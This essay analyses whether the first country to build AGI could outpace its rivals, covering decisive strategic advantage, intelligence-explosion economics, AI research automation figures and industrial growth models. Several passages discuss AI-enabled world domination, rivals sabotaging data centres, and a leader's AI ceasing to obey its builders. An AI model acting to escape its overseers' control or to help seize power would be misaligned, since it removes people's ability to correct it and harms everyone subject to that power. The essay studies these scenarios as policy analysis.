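# Could the First Country to Build AGI Leave Its Rivals Behind? The Argument and Its Historical Comparisons

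## The claim and the premises it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people can. Some strategists, researchers and heads of AI companies argue that the first country to build it could gain an economic and military lead unlike any before, and that its rivals might never catch up. They start from two properties that earlier technologies lacked. AGI could do the research that produces better AI, and anyone with enough computers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Critics answer that technological leads have always eroded, and that intelligence does not automatically produce power. Because AGI has not been built, most of the evidence on both sides is indirect and comes from trends in AI research, economic models and history.

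### The terms

Writers disagree about what counts as AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which a system could reach years earlier.

Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. The boldest statements of the claim are about superintelligence, not AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in *Situational Awareness* that those who have superintelligence will wield "complete dominance over those who don't". Anyone who says that the first country to build AGI wins is therefore also assuming that AGI will soon lead to superintelligence, and in the same country first. Segal calls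 superintelligence "not a given" in *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations.

The leader is the country or bloc that reaches AGI first, and the follower is the one trying to catch up. In most of this literature the two are the United States and China, usually in that order. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the combined power of the chips that train and run AI) in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. But private companies build the systems, so a government may have to bargain for the use of them even if its country leads. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal describes how the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic over surveillance and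 autonomous weapons, and labelled the firm a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran.

The central concept comes from the chapter "Decisive Strategic Advantage?" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom used the term for a lead, in technology and whatever else counts, big enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination", which is a very high bar. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the lead required changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also distinguishes domination from destruction, so a state that can annihilate its rival does not have a decisive strategic advantage if the rival can annihilate it in return.

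A state that is merely much stronger than its rivals does not have a decisive advantage either. Mateusz, who worked on the question at the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the side that was stronger by every measure failed to install or keep the government it wanted. He adds to Bostrom's definition the condition that the leader must be able to impose its will by means it finds morally acceptable. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that people who hold a decisive advantage have reasons not to exploit it, such as a reluctance to risk everything on even odds, and that many of these reasons would not apply to an artificial system. So a country might be able to dominate its rivals but never do it.

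### Three claims that people run together

The weakest claim is that the leader gets richer than its followers. A stronger one is that it becomes dominant, meaning it can impose terms on rivals who resist. The strongest is that its dominance lasts. A country could double its income with AGI and still face a rival whose submarines can destroy its cities. It could also dominate for five years and then lose that position when others built AGI.

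Writing on this subject tends to move from one claim to the next without separating them. Aschenbrenner uses "decisive" for both kinds of lead in the phrase "decisive economic and military advantage", and a few pages later he describes countries that are months behind as "permanently left behind". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, treat the economic part separately. They use the term decisive economic advantage for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance in time.

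Whether a country should race to AGI is a separate question. Mateusz distinguishes the thesis that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage from the theses that American hegemony would be good, that the United States could get there from its present position in reasonable time, and that racing is its best bet even after rivals react. A reader can accept the first thesis and reject the other three.

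### Five premises

The argument for the strongest claim has five working parts.

One premise is that AI progress accelerates once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, a process usually called an intelligence explosion. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), human researchers would no longer limit progress, and if chips or energy became the limit instead, the AI would help design better chips and build them faster. From then on, the rate of progress would depend on how good the best available AI is at AI research. The country with the better AI would therefore improve faster, so a small lead would grow.

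*Scale.* Automated labour turns capability into output. Each copy of the system adds a worker, and the extra output pays for computers to run more copies. But the definition of AGI used here covers only cognitive work, and mines, power stations and factories also need physical labour. Aschenbrenner reaches growth rates in the tens of percent a year by assuming that the AI also solves robotics.

*Persistence.* Rivals cannot copy the technology fast enough. How fast is enough depends on the leader's pace. Being two years behind is a minor problem in a slow-moving field, but a catastrophe if the leader makes decades of progress in that time. Some of the best evidence against this premise comes from the claim's own supporters. Aschenbrenner, for example, thought that American laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal the key algorithms or the trained model.

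*Military conversion.* The lead becomes military superiority, large enough (on Aschenbrenner's account) to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival.

The argument assumes that nobody stops the leader in time and that the leader's AI keeps doing what the leader wants. Either assumption could fail on its own. A rival might bomb or sabotage the data centres. Even if nobody interferes, the AI might stop obeying, and the country that built it would then no longer be the leader in any useful sense.

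The table shows how much of this each claim requires.

| Premise | The leader gets richer | The leader becomes dominant | The dominance lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Helpful, not required | Required if the initial lead is short | As for dominance |
| Scale | Required | Required, unless a few systems are enough, for instance through hacking | Required |
| Persistence | Required only to stay ahead of followers | Required until the leader has converted its lead | Required without limit, unless the leader stops rivals by force |
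| Military conversion | Not required | Required | Required |
| Freedom from interference and loss of control | The AI must work as directed, and rivals must leave it running | Required | Required without limit, at home as well as abroad |

A leader whose rivals never catch up stays dominant for as long as it keeps control of its AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a second route to lasting dominance, in which the leader uses a temporary advantage to shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by attack. That route depends heavily on the leader's willingness to coerce and much less on how long its lead lasts. They also note that a state that wins the race may not stay stable at home.

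The argument needs all five premises to hold. If each had, for illustration, an 80 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be about 33 percent. But they are not independent. A very fast intelligence explosion would best support the first four premises, making persistence and military conversion more likely because followers would have less time to respond. It would also weaken the fifth the most, because it would leave the leader less time to check that its AI was safe and would frighten rivals into acting early.

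### From a philosopher's chapter to government policy

For most of the decade after Bostrom's book, talk of an "AI race" was ambiguous. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the US Senate in May 2023 that regulation could let China make faster progress, he could have been describing ordinary industrial competition. Mateusz dates the end of this ambiguity to 2024 and mainly credits two essays, Aschenbrenner's and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to secure military superiority and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for support. The same year a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme to acquire AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The journalist Garrison Lovely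 pointed out that the commissioners had cited no evidence that Beijing was seeking AGI for a decisive advantage.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accepted the danger but drew a different lesson from it, proposing that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. They compared a state with such a monopoly to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In July 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. By September 2026 President Trump was telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*).

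Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument from an AI company. It argues that an advantage in chips leads to better algorithms and then to "a durable lead in AI itself", because more computing power allows more experiments, which yield better methods, and AI that helps with the research speeds up this cycle. But the paper rejects the idea of a finish line and grants that China could make up for weaker models by putting AI to work across its economy faster.

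Then in September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He wanted companies to slow down, with outside evaluators working inside each one, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. But *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that Amodei would have democracies slow only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows, because a China that pulled ahead could "militarily dominate democracies". Trump and Amodei disagree about how fast to go but agree about what is at stake if China gets there first.

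These supporters have interests at stake, though that doesn't make the claim false. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against copyright rules, and limits on Chinese access to chips help Anthropic's business too. In a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote from a TechCrunch article, Anthropic made an early form of the claim about companies rather than countries. It predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models now exist, but the later cycles have barely started. In May 2026 Anthropic put American systems "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, called the estimate uncertain, and asked for tighter export controls to extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. The American lead still needs export controls to protect it, so it does not yet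 sustain itself.

### The sceptics

The sceptics attack different premises. Segal doubts the first step of the argument, because progress may require new breakthroughs and run into unexpected bottlenecks. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without producing any weapon that lets one state prevail over all others. CNAS argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it won't find them. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, questions what the lead would consist of, since one country could have the best model while the other has the factories, the minerals and the robots. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could dominate the losers completely, and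 argue that racing would be against its interests even if it could. The most pessimistic sceptics accept nearly all of the argument about power and deny only that any country would keep control of a superintelligence, so they expect the first builder to lose along with everyone else.

### What to ask of history

Supporters cite the atomic bomb and the conquistadors, while critics cite wars that the stronger side lost. It is easy to choose comparisons that suit a conclusion. Asking the same five questions about each case makes that harder.

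1. How long did the lead last? What counts is the length of the lead against the time its holder needed to make use of it.
2. Did the advantage reproduce itself? A stock of superior weapons wears out, but a machine that helps to build better machines may widen a lead without further luck. The premises of speed and scale both depend on AGI being like the machine.
3. How many people did it take to use? Leaders in the past needed soldiers, officials and workers, who cost money and could refuse orders. AGI might remove much of that limit.
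4. How easily could others copy it? The answer depends on whether the hard part was an idea, which travels, or an industry, which a follower has to build.
5. Could rivals see it coming? A visible lead gives them time to copy it, to ally against it or to attack. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor an observable one. In that case a rival might miss its chance to respond, and the leader might not know that it was ahead.

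## How a lead of months could become a large lead in capability

If two countries' AI systems improve at the same steady rate, the country that is six months ahead stays six months ahead, and its advantage in capability stays the same size. A lead of months becomes a large lead in capability only if progress speeds up, which supporters of the claim expect to happen in an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if the explosion is rapid, because months could separate a roughly human-level system from a substantially superhuman one.

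### The feedback loop

AI improves because companies use more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. A common measure of the algorithms is software efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a match for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is hardware multiplied by software efficiency, so a laboratory that doubles its efficiency on the same chips gains as much effective compute as if it had doubled its hardware.

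A feedback loop starts when a laboratory uses its AI to do AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and proposing new methods. This research produces better algorithms, which let the laboratory run either a more capable system or more copies of its existing one on the same chips. The laboratory then uses the improved system or extra copies for further research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this software loop from two hardware loops, in which AI improves chip technology or expands chip production. The software loop could be the fastest of the three because it doesn't require building factories.

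The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues answer that it might not, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is much stricter than the usual sense. They call a weaker condition "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the company building it adds no human researchers or chips.

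### The condition for acceleration

Suppose all past work on a laboratory's software adds up to 100 researcher-years. Doubling that total takes another 100, the next doubling takes 200, and the one after that takes 400. A fixed human staff would need twice as long for each doubling as for the one before.

If AI systems take over the work on a fixed stock of chips, and every gain in efficiency produces a proportional gain in research labour, the pace of progress depends on how much each doubling of cumulative effort improves software efficiency. If efficiency exactly doubles, the workforce grows as fast as the effort needed for the next doubling, so every doubling takes the same time. If efficiency more than doubles, the workforce grows faster than the effort needed, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If it less than doubles, progress slows down, even with no humans in the process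 to delay it.

If research is fully automated and hardware is fixed, progress accelerates only when r, which economists call the returns to R&D, is above 1. As Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, returns of 1 mean that doubling the research input doubles efficiency, and returns of 2 mean that it quadruples efficiency. Under these conditions, each doubling of cumulative research input takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is half as long when r is 2 and about 1.4 times as long when r is 0.5.

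Full automation is a special case. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition:

*returns to R&D × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1*

The second and third factors are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a one percent change in another. Because the factors are multiplied together, one small factor can offset two large ones. If an AI barely helps its makers, the second factor is near zero and the productivity of research hardly matters. But the condition does not require AI to do all the work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, criticised Anthropic's argument in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

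### What six months are worth

Suppose two countries each double their effective compute every six months, and one is six months ahead. The leader has twice the follower's effective compute. The leader then automates its AI research, which makes its progress four times faster, so its doubling time falls to a month and a half. Over the next six months, the leader doubles its effective compute four times. The follower doubles once, reaching the level the leader had when it automated. The leader now has 16 times the follower's effective compute, although the follower is still six months behind.

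What happens next depends on the follower. The table gives the leader's effective compute as a multiple of the follower's in three cases.

| Months since the leader automated | Follower automates at month 6 | Follower never automates | Follower automates at month 6, and progress keeps accelerating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 29 |
| 9 | 16 | 45 | 96 |
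| 12 | 16 | 128 | about 1,400 |

If automation speeds up progress once and the new pace holds, the gap widens until the follower automates too, then stays at 16. If the follower never automates, perhaps because it lacks the chips to run enough AI researchers, the gap doubles every two months and the calendar gap grows too. At month 12, the follower reaches a level that the leader passed ten and a half months earlier. In the last column, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, which corresponds to returns of just under 1.2. The calendar gap there stays at six months, but the capability gap grows without limit. Taken literally, the column reaches infinity at month 15, so physical limits would have to break the pattern before then.

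The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks, can be used to translate a factor of 16 in effective compute into capability. On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, so a factor of 16 adds about 18. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. A leader that began less than a third of that distance ahead would end up slightly more than the full distance ahead. That is a big difference between two products, but it doesn't by itself settle whether one country could dominate another.

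### Eth and Davidson's question

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether the loop could run on software alone. They estimated how strongly software progress had responded to research effort in the past. Cunningham and colleagues cite these estimates, along with earlier ones from Epoch AI researchers, as evidence that software progress does not accelerate by itself; with a fixed human staff, it would slow down. Any acceleration has to come from AI joining the staff. Eth and Davidson thought this could be enough, but they did not claim to know that it would be.

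Davidson and a co-author then put numbers on the possibility. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the moment when AI can do all AI research and ask three things:

- How much faster does progress become at first? They assume between 2 and 32 times.
- Does it then speed up further or slow down? They put a 60 percent chance on speeding up.
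- How far can software improve before it hits its limits? They assume between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

They ran the calculation many times, drawing values for these quantities at random each time. In about 60 percent of runs, at least three years of AI progress fitted into one year or less, and in about 40 percent it fitted into four months or less. At least ten years of progress fitted into one year in about 20 percent of runs, and into four months in about 10 percent.

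Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their figure for the distance to the limits involves "a fair amount of guesswork". The percentages also assume full automation of AI research, so they don't indicate whether or when it will happen.

The worked example is cautious compared with their figure for recent growth. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a six-month lead is already a factor of about 3, and a fourfold speed-up turns it into a factor of 100. But the same model suggests that a very large lead could be brief. If the leader packs three years of progress into four months and then reaches the limits of what software can do, a follower six months behind won't have started its own burst when the leader's ends. Once the follower starts, it can make the same progress in four months. The leader would be far ahead for about half a year, and after that its advantage would depend on what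 it had done with that time.

The returns are hard to pin down. Cunningham and colleagues estimate them by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to triple every year, which puts the returns at 1, on the border between speeding up and slowing down. But published estimates of software progress differ widely. One that covers the whole process of building a model is tenfold a year. Another, which covers only pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), is 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. If research effort still triples every year, the returns are about 2.1 with the first estimate and between 0.4 and 0.8 with the second. Whether the loop should speed up or slow down therefore depends on which estimate of past software progress one accepts.

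### What could break the loop

Ho and Whitfill think the empirical work so far rests on flawed data and models, and that experiments would do more than further argument to settle the question. One problem is that staff and computing power grew together, so the historical record can't show what a hundred times as many researchers would achieve with the same chips, which is roughly what automation would bring. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

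A shortage of chips could limit how much AI researchers speed up progress, because AI research uses so much hardware. Epoch AI estimates that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and would use some of them just to run. If experiments take up half of a project's time, researchers who think infinitely fast would only double the pace. Better researchers might design better experiments, though, and need fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in the relative prices of research labour and experimental computing to estimate how far the first can replace the second, but their results were inconclusive. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts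 of staff and computing or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff or twice the chips.

The need for large final training runs may also limit progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large models, so many of the best ideas help only when a company also trains on more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which automated researchers discover brilliant algorithms but capabilities stagnate until enough chips arrive to use them. But they also suggest that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they kept scaling up and had no reason to look for others. In that case, AI researchers confined to a fixed stock of chips might find algorithms that don't need more hardware.

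Another problem is that AI will speed up some parts of the work more than others. If training a model requires two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them free, total efficiency doubles, but the gains then stop until AI can improve the other. Some tasks also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Data might also limit progress in this way if, as the researcher Beren Millidge argues, most of what looks like algorithmic progress has really come from better data.

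For a contest between countries, the most important of these objections may be about breadth. Software that improves AI is easy to test, because developers can measure whether it speeds up training. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow, checkable abilities than in everything AI does. A country could then lead by years in mathematics, coding and algorithm design while its systems improved at an ordinary rate in messier work, such as running a supply chain or planning a campaign. In that case, the table's figures for effective compute would be correct but quite misleading as a guide to the country's power.

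A write-up of the paper's lessons for METR (2026), by two of its authors, found no overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. A bottleneck also might not help the follower. If chips limit progress, a small lead in algorithms won't grow into a large one, but the country with most of the chips will still move fastest.

### What AI contributes to AI research now

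The best public evidence comes from AI companies themselves, and nearly all of it is self-reported. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's own AI research its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a human. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At that level, which Anthropic labels "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work had reached AL5.

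Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and no outsider has published a replication. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the shares correspond to time, and Claude did its 26 percent instantly while everything else stayed the same, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times faster. This calculation is too crude to be an estimate, since Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, but it shows how Claude could lead a substantial share of the work while the overall pace rises only modestly.

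Measures of speed are weaker still. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that the company's Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed, with low confidence, that the real acceleration of their labour was about 1.55-fold. It also suggested that well-informed employees who had thought the matter through would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. METR has found it hard to get calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. In its own survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. An earlier METR study measured experienced programmers instead of asking them, and found that the AI tools of early 2025 had slowed them down.

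Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to test their condition. With the values given earlier, acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that would compound to roughly a ninefold gain. A fourfold gain equals 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold, and they consider fourfold very likely an overestimate. Redwood's figure of 1.55-fold would give about 3 percent a point.

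The result is reassuring about the average over the past two years, but less so about the present. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of those sixteen points, the figure would be 19 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They describe the calculation as rough, and it also pairs a survey about Mythos Preview with a different model's index score.

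Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of its human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. The company also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although lines of code are a poor measure of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration in which nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing what they found.

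OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Its September post *Research acceleration* gave more detail on how its researchers use coding agents, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the post as a sign of how far such tools had spread during the year. The data in both announcements come from the company and describe how much AI its researchers use. The 100-fold rise suggests that AI labour is valuable, but it also means that research effort is growing much faster than the threefold a year in the calibration. If software progress doesn't rise to match, the returns to that effort are lower than 1.

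Forecasters were doubtful before most of this evidence appeared. In August 2025 METR published a pilot study in which experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and skilled amateur forecasters 8 percent, that the growth of effective compute would become three times faster by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. The two forecasts concern different events, because a system could build its successor and still take as long as people do if progress is limited by the time experiments take.

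*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have really automated, and proposes tracking quantities such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. The evidence now comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in *When AI Builds AI*, so an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

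Better data might not give much warning, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size in later generations of AI. In this model, the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1.

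## How automated labour could let one economy outgrow the rest

A better AI model makes a country richer only when it is used, and until now the supply of workers has limited how much any country could produce. A mill owner who bought a second loom needed a second weaver. Later looms let one weaver do the work of many, but they could not increase the supply of weavers.

AGI would let a company buy labour the way it buys equipment. It could use the income from its AI systems to buy chips and run more copies of them. If robots can also do physical work, factories can make the robots that build more factories. Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce because extra factories would stand idle for lack of staff. Most investment therefore only replaces what has worn out. An economy that could manufacture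 its workers could invest far more of its output in growth.

Economic growth has sped up before. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* divides human history into three eras, with doubling times of about a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years for industry. Three eras are too few to establish a pattern, but they give reason to doubt that today's growth rate is the maximum.

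### From cognitive work to physical work

AGI need only do cognitive work, so the loop would close first in places like software firms. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases of an "industrial explosion". In the first, AI directs human labour. In the second, robots and factories build more robots and factories without people. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, or building things atom by atom. A country still in the first phase needs many people to do physical work, however good its AI is.

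Binder thinks the second phase would follow fairly directly from AGI. He argues that a system that can do every remote job must already handle real-time control and spatial reasoning, which are most of what a robot needs. The hardware has existed for decades. Industrial arms are stronger and more precise than human ones, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. These examples show that a machine under competent control can do skilled work, though existing machines may not be able to do every job in a mine or on a building site. Binder also concedes that current AI is not close to AGI.

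Robot labour could be cheap if the robots worked. A $30,000 robot that ran around the clock, replacing labour at $30 an hour, would earn back its price in six weeks. Full-sized humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts containing Binder's detailed calculations. But makers build them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering, from parts similar to a car's.

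### How fast factories could copy themselves

The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Economists can combine these tables with data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out to calculate how quickly an economy could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum rate. Binder applied von Neumann's method to about 400 American industries, assuming full automation but no other new technology.

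The table adds one obstacle at a time. It assumes that factories run day and night with normal stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year (continuous) | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Harder mining and dearer fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 |
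| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Consumption slows growth more than any physical obstacle in the table, which could matter in a contest between states. If two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race. Being able to hold down consumption would be one reason it could.

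Forethought's estimates are similar. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI, and thinks the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks as technology approaches its limits. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also estimates faster growth in a later part, which assumes production is redesigned around cheap robot labour, with a central estimate of a doubling every four to eight months.

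These speeds apply to an economy that has already reorganised itself. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output now and would make up 17 percent in the fastest-growing version. That shift takes time because the machine tools needed to make more machine tools are scarce. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. So a country would not be visibly outproducing its rivals within a year of getting AGI.

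In this calculation, energy and material limits slow growth but don't stop it. Oil runs short once the capital stock has grown about fourfold. An economy running on nuclear power, or on solar with batteries, would take roughly a year and a half to double, ignoring delays and consumption. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its costs has a small effect on the total.

In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that the most advanced semiconductors might be the main bottleneck, because the sector is extremely complex and takes years to expand. The author replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a country can offset long lead times by building more capacity at once. But the author had not looked at chips in detail and allowed that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader industrial category.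 The tables show cost, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to increase production.

Another reader argued that growth should slow if people run out of things to want, and asked who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that factories can supply each other, and that an arms race has no natural limit. That answer fits a contest between governments rather well, whether or not it holds for consumers.

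Actual robot production is tiny by comparison. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but they call the trend anomalous because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing and few humanoids can do much useful work. The established robotic arm industry made about 570,000 arms a year, and its output took eight years to double.

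Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became capable of most manual work at the end of 2027. The first constraint would be factories, which take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant is quicker. The second would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The existing supply of reducers would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible.

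Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would at first replace only a small part of it. The estimate assumes ordinary human engineers and managers and leaves out robots that help to build robots, so it describes only the start of an industrial explosion, but that is when a leader would be trying to pull away. If the United States led in AI and China could build factories three times as fast, the United States might not be able to turn its lead in AI into a lead in machines.

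### Davidson's growth equation

Even doubling every year is steady exponential growth, so two countries that both do it keep the same relative size, just as two AI programmes improving at the same rate do. The country that starts first stays larger, and Binder points out that a two-year head start means four times the production. One country keeps outgrowing another only if its percentage growth rate is higher, and the relative gap widens by itself only if growth rates rise with the size of the economy.

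Automated labour could let one economy outgrow the rest by helping it produce more new ideas. With the same technology, twice the workers and machines produce about twice the output, because a country can set up a second copy of everything. But as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains, doubling workers and machines also doubles the resources available for research. Any number of firms can use the resulting ideas at once, so output more than doubles. In the past, a richer country could not simply buy a larger population, which limited how much growth led to further growth. With AGI, it could buy more automated workers and researchers, and each round of growth would make the next one faster.

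Tom Davidson turned this into an argument about countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative, with conclusions "lightly held". He represents superexponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, with this equation:

*Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)*

Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and its growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. If k is 0.001, a leader that starts at 60 initially grows 6 percent a year, and a follower that starts at 40 initially grows 4 percent. The table compares them with two countries of the same starting sizes that both grow at a steady 5 percent a year.

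| Years | Leader, accelerating | Follower, accelerating | Leader's share | Leader, steady | Follower, steady | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 98 | 65 | 60% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 125 | 83 | 60% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 131 | 87 | 60% |

Under steady growth the shares never change, but under accelerating growth the leader's share barely moves for years and then rises sharply. The follower's economy still more than doubles in 15 years. But it reaches each level of output eight years and four months after the leader, and by the end the leader's economy can grow enormously in that time.

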